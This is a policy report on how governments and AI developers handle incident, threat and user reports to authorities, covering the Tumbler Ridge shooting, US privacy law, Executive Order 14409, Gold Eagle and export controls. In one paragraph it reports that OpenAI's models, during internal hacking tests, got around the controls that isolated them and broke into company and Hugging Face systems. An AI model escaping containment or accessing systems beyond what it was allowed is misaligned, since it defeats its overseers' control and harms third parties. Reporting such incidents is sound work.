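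The bill would also let regulators exchange information with other public authorities, such as the tax office, and with government departments, according to *Information sharing* (2025), a paper from DSIT, the British technology ministry. Each exchange would have to be relevant and proportionate to a permitted purpose. A recipient would need the consent of any identifiable business before passing the information on for a different purpose.

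That is a use restriction, but its aim differs from Australia's. Its permitted purposes include the regulators' own work, and the ministry's paper mentions no ban on using a report to penalize the company that sent it. The paper also does not propose putting the NCSC's promise of confidentiality into law. A statute would therefore require British companies to tell regulators about attacks, while only a memorandum would protect what they tell the NCSC in confidence.

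On October 19, 2026, the UK government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, leaving the details to later regulations and consultation. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* adds that the government would restrict international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An American developer's report to a British regulator could therefore still reach the US government, which the British memorandum does not bind.

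## AI companies' reports to the police about their users

The schemes described so far mainly protect the organization that files a report. When an AI company reports a user to the police, the user may have more to lose than the company, but usually doesn't know about the report and can't correct it.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school and killed five children and a teacher before killing herself, according to DW. About 25 other people were injured.

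OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the company's automated system flagged the account in June 2025 for describing scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees debated whether to tell the police, but company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. A lawsuit on behalf of an injured 12-year-old alleges that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). That phrase could be the name of a category in OpenAI's software rather than a finding that she had a plan.

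Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. She wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

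The letter says work on the new criteria began "several months ago", apparently before the shooting. If so, OpenAI might have caught its mistake by applying the criteria to accounts it had already banned. In March, Solomon made a similar request, asking OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

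British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Nobody can know that, because police might have visited the shooter in June 2025 and found no reason to act, though they would have had an earlier warning to consider if another came. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI is separately challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

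Canada has not yet changed the law. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) describes Bill C-34, introduced in June, as a direct response to the shooting, and says it is uncertain whether existing law required OpenAI to report. The bill was still in committee on December 5, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

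The bill's main provisions on police reports, in the text published by the Parliament of Canada, would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when a chatbot company should notify the RCMP and what it should send. They would not order the company to notify the police. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Unlike OpenAI's threshold, that wording doesn't require the danger to be imminent, so it could well have covered the June 2025 account. Companies would also have to tell the commission what criteria they use, if any, and how often they notified the police. The bill would not require them to search for harmful content.

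### When US law lets a company tell the police

In the US, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of users' messages, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Combs Waterkotte. It also bars them from giving account records, such as a user's name, to US government bodies. Both bans have exceptions.

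The most important exception here lets a company give messages to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The 2001 version required "immediate danger", but Congress removed "immediate" the following year. A company can therefore act on a threat with no stated date, as long as it honestly believes the police need to know without delay. The exception works like a small safe harbor because it protects a company that makes an honest mistake. But it only permits disclosure, so a company that stays silent doesn't violate the act.

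The exception fits a case like Tumbler Ridge poorly, because the act defines a governmental entity as a US federal, state or local body. Read literally, the exception doesn't let a company send a user's messages directly to the RCMP. A developer could send them to the FBI, which could alert Canada, or argue that the user had consented by accepting a privacy policy that mentions the police. The ban on sharing account records with governmental entities uses the same definition, so OpenAI could probably have told the RCMP who the user was, but not what she had written. OpenAI has not suggested that this influenced its decision.

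It isn't certain that the act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages and services that store or process customers' data. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that both prompts and answers are protected contents. Courts have long treated what people type into a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer receives it. She adds that a federal agent cited the act when seeking a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, though the agent may have simply copied standard wording. A panel of lawyers described by Perkins Coie also thought the act probably covers many chatbots.

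The main argument against applying the Stored Communications Act to chatbots is that its rule for data processing protects only messages that the provider may not access for other purposes, and many AI companies use chats to train models. In 2024 a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the act partly because they used customers' content for their own purposes, but the state's supreme court then agreed to review the decision. If courts applied that reasoning to chatbots, a developer could give the police any conversation that its own terms allowed. It would also have less protection from subpoenas in private lawsuits, because lawyers probably can't subpoena chats from AI providers if the act applies, according to Colorado Lawyer.

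### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Congress requires one kind of report. A provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. The law doesn't require providers to look for the material. A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first failure. The law also protects providers from most lawsuits and criminal charges over their reports, unless they act maliciously or recklessly.

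AI companies voluntarily search for child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports to NCMEC between January and June 2026. In 12,614 of them, software had matched an upload to a known image. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images, and 193 concerned other exploitation, such as grooming or an imminent risk to a child. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* says the company's reports may include information about both the user and the victim, along with the illegal content.

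Using a classifier to detect illegal images is riskier for innocent users than matching files to known images. In 2021 a San Francisco father photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and Google reported him. Police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. This problem would arise more often in a reporting channel for threats of violence, because there is no catalogue of known threats to compare a conversation with.

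### When a company acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, so a company that reads its customers' messages for its own reasons doesn't violate it. The police can usually look at whatever the company's staff have already seen. But the amendment applies if the company acts as the government's agent. To decide whether it did, courts commonly ask whether the government encouraged the search, or knew about it and accepted it, and whether the company was trying to help the police or had its own purposes. OpenAI has obvious reasons of its own to remove violent users, so its ordinary reviews look like private searches.

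*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) concerned what happens after a company makes a report. AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email with a known abuse image. AOL closed Walter Ackerman's account and sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four attachments. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a governmental entity because of the special powers and duties Congress had given it, and that even if it wasn't, it had acted as the government's agent. Nobody at AOL had opened the email, so the analyst had gone beyond AOL's private search and carried out a government search without a warrant. Courts later upheld Ackerman's conviction because they found that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

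The ruling means Congress couldn't necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment by sending AI companies' reports to a private clearinghouse. It also gives developers a reason to send only what their staff have read, because the police may need a warrant to open a conversation that software flagged and the developer forwarded unread. Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant even when the files are images that software has matched to known ones.

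A law that ordered developers to scan private conversations would be much riskier for prosecutors. A court could treat every scan as a warrantless government search of people nobody suspected. Defendants could then ask judges to exclude their chats and any evidence the police found through them. Such limits on derivative use would protect the user, but they could also free someone who had planned an attack. The law on child sexual abuse material reduces this risk because it requires providers to report the material but not to search for it. Courts have relied on that distinction when rejecting claims that providers are government agents.

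Strong pressure can have a similar effect to a legal requirement. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to railroad drug tests that federal rules allowed but did not require, because the government had removed the legal barriers to testing and made clear that it wanted the results. A safe harbor for reporting users would also remove legal barriers. If officials combined it with repeated demands for reports, a defense lawyer could compare the situation to *Skinner*, though the Court upheld the tests as reasonable. The lawyer's case would be considerably stronger if an American official made a request like Solomon's, to recheck a year of flagged messages for the police.

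A user also has to show a reasonable expectation of privacy in the chats, or another interest that the Fourth Amendment protects. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) argue in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* that the Supreme Court's June decision in *Chatrie v. United States* undercuts the claim that people give up their privacy by typing into a company's system. But the decision doesn't mention AI, and the lawyers on the Perkins Coie panel warned that users might have weaker claims if a service shares their data with many outside tools.

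### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how the company decides whether to report a user to the police. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it together with the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behavior. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation using structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioral experts in difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This wording is close to the old wording, so most of the change since June 2025 is in how staff interpret it.

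Anthropic's published policy mainly covers government requests for user data. Anthropic requires valid legal process, such as a warrant or subpoena, unless it believes that immediate disclosure may prevent imminent physical harm or death. According to its *Government Requests Report*, it normally tells users about requests for their data, except in emergencies or when the law forbids it. These pages don't explain when Anthropic would contact the police on its own initiative about a user who seemed violent.

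Neither company's pages on these policies give a count of such referrals. The closest figures in OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* cover requests that came from governments between July and December 2025:

| Type of request | Received | Led to disclosure | Accounts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account records and other non-content data | 224 | 146 | 307 |
| Contents of conversations | 75 | 62 | 84 |
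| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 |

OpenAI disclosed data in one of ten emergencies. It may have been strict about disclosure, or it may have had no relevant data in the other nine. The table can't show how often OpenAI called the police itself, or what happened when it did.

Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. It bans accounts for many reasons, including use from unsupported countries, so these numbers are weak evidence of how accurately it judges violence. Users can appeal a mistaken ban, but they can't undo a police visit that results from a mistaken report.

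### Missed warnings and false alarms

Supporters of more reporting can point out that OpenAI's employees worried about the right person and still didn't call the police. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects that an American company made that decision alone and that no Canadian regulator could examine it. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues instead for requiring companies to disclose more about how they handle such cases.

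Few people plan killings, so even accurate software will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning to kill someone. If software catches 90 of these planners but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, it will flag about 10,000 harmless people along with the 90 planners. Human reviewers then decide which cases to send to the police.

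| Stage | Planners | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| Using the chatbot | 100 | About 100 million |
| Flagged by software | 90 | About 10,000 |
| Reported by strict reviewers | 45 | 100 |
| Reported by lenient reviewers | 80 | 1,000 |

In this invented example, the lenient reviewers report 35 more planners and 900 more harmless people. Whether that is worthwhile depends heavily on how the police respond. The 900 mistakes might be tolerable if an officer trained in mental health phones first, but some could end in injury or death if armed officers arrive at night. OpenAI has cited the distress of an unexpected police visit as a reason to avoid too many reports.

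The risk of lawsuits pushes companies toward the lenient approach. After Tumbler Ridge, a developer can easily imagine being sued over a warning it didn't pass on, while the emergency exception protects it if it reports the wrong person in good faith. Most of the harm from a false report falls on the harmless user. A legal duty to report, with large fines for failing to do so, would strengthen this incentive unless companies also faced consequences for careless reports.

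Police reports would also make some people less open with chatbots. Noor Al-Sibai of Futurism wrote that users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might refer conversations to the police. Angry comments are weak evidence that people changed their behavior, but the concern is reasonable. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot and accept its suggestion to call a crisis line. If he expects a police visit, he might say nothing or switch to an open model on his own computer, where nobody would notice a real plan. Novelists and crime researchers might avoid subjects that look suspicious out of context.

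AI companies' reports to the police can grow into general surveillance if agencies keep them and later search them for other purposes, as the FBI did with some intelligence data. A classifier that flags planned shootings can also flag illegal drug use or plans for a protest, and the change might require only a new instruction.

### What a firewall for users would need

Most threat sharing doesn't require a user's name. A defender needs to know how an attacker got past a safeguard, while police trying to prevent a shooting need to know who the person is and where they are. A developer could therefore use separate channels, with different rules, for these two kinds of report.

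| | Threat report | Emergency report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Warn defenders about a method | Stop someone from being hurt |
| Receiving body | A cyber defense agency, an AI testing center or other developers | A police contact available at all hours |
| User's identity | Replaced by a code that only the developer can reverse | Included |
| Conversation | Passages that show the method | Passages that show the danger and that a reviewer has read |
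| Permitted use | Defense and research | Protecting life and prosecuting the planned violence |
| Later steps | Police need legal process to get the name | Police delete the report if they find no danger |

Developers already remove identities from some published reports. For example, OpenAI described a banned user only as someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. Removing names works less well for private reports that contain whole prompts, because a person's employer, town and illness may still identify them. Staff would have to cut the prompts down by hand, which CISA 2015 doesn't require. Investigators pursuing a foreign spy would lose some time getting a court order for the name, but other developers could start blocking the spy's method immediately.

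The emergency channel would need its own use restriction. Suppose a woman's messages suggest that she plans to shoot her former husband, and also mention that she buys illegal painkillers. The police should be able to use the apparent threat to protect him, but not use the mention of painkillers to charge her. The restriction would also have to cover derivative use, or an officer could use the message as a reason to watch her dealer.

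Reviewers should decide what to report under the company's own criteria, and officials should not tell them which users or opinions to look for. This would protect users from political pressure and help prosecutors argue that the company had searched on its own behalf. The company could tell users about a report once doing so no longer endangered anyone or an investigation, and let them correct the record. Police could tell the company whether each report had been useful, so that reviewers could learn from their mistakes. Publishing the total numbers of reports and false alarms would let outsiders judge whether the threshold for reporting was too strict or too lenient.

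Banned users can move to another developer's chatbot, and removing names from threat reports makes it harder for that developer to recognize them. Sharing every banned user's name would help, but it would create a blacklist that people could not see or challenge. A reasonable compromise might be to share a name only when the developer that banned the user is worried enough to call the police, and to have the other companies delete it if the police find no danger.

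## US government channels for AI developers in 2026

Congress has not passed a law specifically for frontier developers' voluntary reports to the federal government. Instead, the executive branch has set up channels on its own authority, most of them in 2026. Developers deciding whether to use one have very little in writing about what officials may later do with the information.

The oldest of these channels has the clearest rules, mainly because they come from a statute. In January 2025 CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, named after the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the agency's partnership with companies. It explains what AI companies can usefully report about attacks and vulnerabilities, and how CISA will share the information. Companies can mark a report with a traffic-light color, from red (only the named recipients may see it) to clear (anyone may).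 These colors, a convention among security staff, cover who may see a report but not whether a regulator may use it. The playbook relies on CISA 2015 to limit regulatory use. A developer therefore gets the same protection, with the same gaps, as any other company that shares an indicator, and can't count on it for new reports whenever the law lapses.

### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 the White House was preparing an order that would extend existing information-sharing programs to AI companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Set to Sign AI Cybersecurity Directive as Soon as Thursday* (2026). The order President Trump signed on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't mention those programs. It calls for a clearinghouse for software flaws and a framework for showing new models to the government.

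The order gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who heads the White House's cybersecurity office. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can choose whether to take part. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate scanning for flaws, check that they are real, and decide which need patches first. This would suit a developer whose model has found a flaw in a bank's software, but it would be little use to the hypothetical developer that missed six weeks of attacks, because that developer's report is about the attackers and the developer's own alarms. The order has no rule on what agencies may do with the flaws they learn about.

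Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give agencies access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. This access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

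The word "use" suggests that the framework is meant to cover what agencies may do with a model as well as who may see it, but the order leaves the terms to the officials and developers who design the framework. Strict terms might let the NSA test how well a model hacks but forbid the agency to hack with it, and forbid the Commerce Department to base export controls on the results, while weak terms might allow any official purpose. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so outsiders can't tell how strict the terms are.

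Whatever the terms are, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The law should stop an official from passing a model's design to a rival, but it wouldn't stop another official from using the test results against the developer.

The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as covered, based on classified tests of its hacking ability. Agencies will share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might volunteer a model and learn only that it was covered. Under the order, being covered only makes a model eligible for the framework. But a Commerce official could reasonably see it as a reason for export controls, and nothing in the order forbids that. Commerce also helps design the framework, through its standards institute.

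Another section directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under the laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. This makes developers' reports more valuable to prosecutors and gives professional security testers more reason to worry about being reported by mistake. CISA 2015 helps testers a little, because its list of crimes that officials may pursue with an indicator includes identity fraud and computer fraud but not wire fraud. Prosecutors could therefore use an indicator in a wire fraud case only if the crime arose from a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm.

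Developers might also worry about their own conduct. OpenAI said that in July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, its models got around the controls that isolated them. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The order's priorities for prosecutors include "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone then uses for an unlawful purpose. An accident during testing is probably not a crime, because the computer-fraud law generally requires a person to have intended the unauthorized access. But a developer deciding whether to call the FBI about such an accident would know that prosecutors had instructions to look for similar cases.

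Like most executive orders, this one creates no right enforceable against the government in court. If an agency misused a developer's model, the developer could not sue under the order but might be able to sue for breach of the agreement it had signed. The wording of that agreement therefore matters more than that of the order.

### Gold Eagle

The White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. It had already begun to "intake and prioritize" flaws from many industries, according to the announcement as quoted in Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them.

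Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, said developers of open-source models were taking part, but he did not name them, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Anthropic was likely to participate, having committed to give federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence.

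The announcement left out most of what a company's lawyers would ask about. SC Media noted that the administration had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Mayer Brown listed further gaps:

- Which AI developers, software companies and infrastructure operators take part
- How long findings stay inside the group before others hear of them
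- Whether a software company may warn its own customers in the meantime
- What participants promise to do about writing and installing patches
- How the program will affect what regulators expect of companies that have flaws to fix

CISA 2015 fills some of these gaps, because it limits what agencies may do with a software flaw that a developer shares. But developers generally have to use Homeland Security's channel to get the law's immunity from suit, and the order put the Treasury in charge of forming the clearinghouse. If a developer reported a flaw to a Treasury system and the software's maker sued over the release of confidential product details, the developer might not have immunity. Officials could solve this by having CISA, the Homeland Security agency, receive every report, and they may already have done so.

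Under the order, the clearinghouse is also supposed to discover flaws itself, but CISA 2015 protects only information that companies share. Suppose a government scan finds that a national bank has left a known flaw open for a year. Because the bank reported nothing, this looks like independent discovery. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and can fine them, is a bureau of the Treasury, and no rule in the order keeps the scan results from its examiners. A bank that expects examiners to see the results has a good reason to stay out of a voluntary program, even though its flaws may be the ones that most need finding.

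Companies that receive Gold Eagle's warnings also take on some risk. If attackers break into a hospital through a flaw it was warned about a month earlier, patients' lawyers can argue that it knew and did nothing. CISA 2015 doesn't create a duty to act on a warning, but a lawyer could find that duty in negligence or medical privacy law. A small hospital with two computer technicians might prefer not to receive fifty warnings a week that it has no time to act on.

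### The task force and the missing reports

In the fall, the administration looked at why companies were not reporting more. It gave much of the work to a White House AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that CISA was not part of the project. Its absence is awkward for efforts to increase reporting, because CISA runs the channel that gives companies immunity.

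At its first meeting, the task force set up subcommittees on working with private infrastructure operators, on incident reporting and response, and on law enforcement. On November 12 its members discussed how to get operators in fields such as banking, energy and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes, relaying a Reuters report, describes this as a discussion of possible approaches. The task force did not adopt a new rule or legal protection.

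Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of the task force, spoke at the same meeting about national standards for AI developers that would cover how they report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. In mid-November, the task force was therefore considering legal reassurance for companies that attackers target and standards for companies whose models attackers use. Developers could reasonably ask whether they would get any of that reassurance.

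On November 23 Clayton also became acting National Cyber Director while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, waited for Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). One official now oversees the intelligence agencies, the White House cyber office and a task force with a law-enforcement subcommittee. This could help prevent the kind of confusion that kept al-Mihdhar's name from the right FBI agents in 2001, but it also makes it harder to assure a developer that what it tells one part of the government will stay there. Clayton can't charge anyone, and the Justice Department still decides whom to prosecute. Even so, a developer would want a written rule on what the subcommittees may tell each other before giving one of them its log review.

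### The memorandum of December 7

In a December 7 memorandum on voluntary reporting, the White House told agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to take any lawful steps needed to encourage companies to share information with the government and each other (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). *White House sends urgent message to private sector* (The News International, 2026) describes the memorandum as a temporary fix in case Congress fails to renew CISA 2015, which was due to expire four days later.

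Agencies are supposed to look for ways to reduce the liability companies can face for reporting incidents, including those they aren't legally required to disclose. According to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026), companies remain responsible for fixing the vulnerabilities they report and strengthening their own defenses. EPA attaches a similar condition to its penalty waiver. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, adds that the memorandum covers individuals as well as companies, if they report in order to repair or prevent harm. That would be broader than Australia's rules, which protect a company but apparently not its directors.

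These accounts describe the memorandum as an instruction to agencies to create a safe harbor, though some headlines called the memorandum itself a safe harbor. If the hypothetical developer had sent in its log review on December 8, no agency would yet have promised it anything new.

Press accounts differ on what the memorandum's 12-month period means. Stan writes that agencies will spend it encouraging companies to share. 정 describes it as a deadline for agencies to prepare their measures, and The News International as the time the memorandum covers. If it is a deadline, a company might wait until December 2027 to find out what protection it has. If the memorandum lasts only 12 months, an agency that took ten months to write a policy might offer it for only two.

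A deadline could also delay reports. The developer already knows about its six weeks, but it might get no leniency if it reports them in January and a lot if it waits until the fall. Its lawyers would probably advise it to wait, even though the intruders might still be inside the victims' networks. Agencies could avoid this by announcing early that any leniency will also cover reports made since December 7.

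It is also unclear which liability the agencies would reduce. Easing the legal risk of sharing might mean only that a company wouldn't be liable for giving customers' data to the government, which would largely repeat CISA 2015. But Stan also writes that a company could be shielded from legal exposure arising from the incident itself. That would cover the missed alarms and go well beyond CISA 2015.

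Clayton called the memorandum an "unequivocal message" to operators of critical infrastructure "and other sectors", so a frontier developer seems to qualify. But a developer would need promises from different agencies than a power company would. It would want the Federal Trade Commission to promise not to open cases based on voluntary reports, and the Commerce Department to promise that what CAISI learns won't go to the export-control bureau.

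### Whom an executive promise binds

Suppose an agency responds to the memorandum by promising not to use voluntary reports against the companies that send them, and the developer then reports its six weeks.

| Who might act on the six weeks | Would the agency's promise stop them? |
|---|---|
| The agency that made the promise | Yes, for as long as it keeps the promise |
| Another federal agency | Only if it makes the same promise, or a superior with authority over it orders it to |
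| Federal prosecutors | Only if the Justice Department agrees |
| A state attorney general | No, but federal officials could decline to hand over the report |
| A victim suing for negligence | No |
| A journalist who requests the report | Possibly, because a promise of secrecy makes it easier to withhold |
| A later administration | It could withdraw the promise |

A presidential memorandum that told state judges to dismiss negligence suits against companies that had reported attacks would probably fail, because the president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to make domestic law. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had declared in a 2005 memorandum that state courts would reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, as an international court had required. Texas refused, and the Court held that the memorandum did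 not bind the state's courts.

Private suits are therefore the largest gap. In the earlier example, the $1.5 million expected cost of suits made silence cheaper even after the agency waived its whole penalty, and no agency can remove that cost under this memorandum.

A federal agency could strengthen its case for withholding a developer's report under the Freedom of Information Act by promising in writing to keep the report confidential, though the executive branch can't add an exemption to the act. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the act's exemption for confidential business information applies at least when a company customarily keeps the information private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. State public-records laws would still apply to any copy that a state agency held.

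The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. If the developer's lapse ended in November 2026, federal agencies could bring a case until November 2031, almost three years after a new president takes office in January 2029. Unlike CISA 2015, an ordinary policy statement doesn't guarantee that reports stay protected after the statement ends.

In practice, executive-branch promises can last a long time. EPA's Audit Policy has lasted since 1995 under presidents of both parties, and the FAA has offered pilots some kind of waiver for even longer. Both agencies depend on a steady supply of reports, and many companies or pilots would notice if the agencies broke their word. A promise to half a dozen AI developers would have fewer defenders, and a scandal involving one of them could end it.

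Courts sometimes make the government keep a promise that someone relied on. Pennsylvania's highest court overturned Bill Cosby's sexual assault conviction for this reason in 2021. An earlier prosecutor had publicly declined to charge Cosby, who then testified in a civil case, and a later prosecutor used that testimony against him. A developer that relied on an agency's promise when making a report could make a similar argument. But Pennsylvania's decision doesn't bind federal courts, and the argument would be weaker if the promise came with the usual statement that it created no enforceable rights.

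An agency could give stronger protection by writing a regulation. The FAA's ban on using pilots' reports is a regulation, so the FAA has to follow it until it formally changes the rule. Writing or changing a regulation usually involves publishing a draft and considering public comments, and 12 months is a short time to do that. CISA has been working on the CIRCIA rule for more than four years. Agencies that want to show results by December 2027 are more likely to issue policy statements, which are faster to write but easy for a later administration to withdraw.

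### The models that Anthropic withdrew in June

Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license for releasing a model. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

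The order did not prevent this, because the clause on licensing limits only what its own section authorizes. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export control. A developer could easily misread the licensing clause as a general promise against government control of releases.

Whether the government relied on voluntarily shared information is only partly known. David Sacks said that a trusted partner reported the weakness in Fable 5's safeguard. If he was right, the information that led to the export controls came from outside the government, but Sacks, a presidential adviser, had an interest in defending the decision. Public accounts do not establish whether the partner approached officials or answered their questions, whether it used a legally protected channel, or whether officials drew on anything Anthropic had shown CAISI in earlier tests. Officials also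 worried that foreign military intelligence might get the models, and they could have had their own sources for that.

The framework's terms on "use" could hardly have protected Anthropic, because Commerce acted on June 12 and agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to design the framework. The terms might matter in a similar dispute in the future if they restrict Commerce.

The government also asked OpenAI to restrict the first release of its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI did. Lawfare's analysis argues that the two episodes amount to a licensing system in practice. Anthropic faced an order with criminal penalties, while OpenAI received only a request. But OpenAI would have known about the order, and it is hard to call the request entirely voluntary when the official making it could turn to an agency that had recently forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

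Developers could draw opposite lessons from what happened in June. One might conclude that it should show officials its models earlier, since Anthropic might have avoided nearly three weeks of public withdrawal if it and the government had settled their dispute about the safeguard before the release. Another might conclude that it should say as little as possible about weaknesses in its safeguards. Which lesson is right depends on whether the people who test a model can pass their findings directly to the people who can forbid its export, and the order puts no barrier between CAISI and the export-control bureau.

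### The weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. US officials briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

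CISA 2015, which was still in force, is the law that fits best. It defines a security vulnerability to include any attribute of a "process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control. Encryption is a security control and an encryption algorithm is a procedure, so a mathematical weakness in one probably counts. If so, a report of that weakness would be exempt from public-records requests and the limits on regulatory use would apply, whichever federal agency received it.

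Immunity from suit would depend on how the companies reported the weakness. Homeland Security's automated channel would have sent it to seven agencies at once, which is a dangerous way to handle such a secret. A careful company would have spoken to a few specialists at the NSA instead, and would probably have given up the immunity by doing so. The law works well for lists of malicious addresses, which are more useful the more people see them, but it gives companies the strongest protection when they report a rare and dangerous discovery in the least careful way.

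The companies may also have needed CISA 2015's antitrust protection. They are rivals that issued a joint statement, and both are withholding their methods and bringing forward their own switch to newer encryption. If they discussed the weaknesses with each other to help stop attacks, the law would probably cover those discussions while it is in force.

The other schemes offered little. CIRCIA's protections cover reports of cyber incidents, and nobody had broken into a system. Gold Eagle handles software flaws, but a weakness in an algorithm affects every program that uses it, so one patch can't fix it. The December 7 memorandum was not issued until two days after the announcement.

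For this report, espionage is a more important later use than fines. The NSA could use the weaknesses to read messages that other countries have not yet moved to newer encryption. CISA 2015 may not prevent this, for the same reason it may not keep the agency from exploiting a software flaw. A 2017 White House charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*, sets up a group of agencies to decide whether the government should disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. The charter is another executive promise, with the limits already described.

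The government seems to have chosen defense, at least in part. On December 2, before the companies' announcement, the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. But this warning doesn't prevent the NSA from reading old messages it has recorded from others. Anthropic and OpenAI have no obvious way to find out whether it does, or to stop it.

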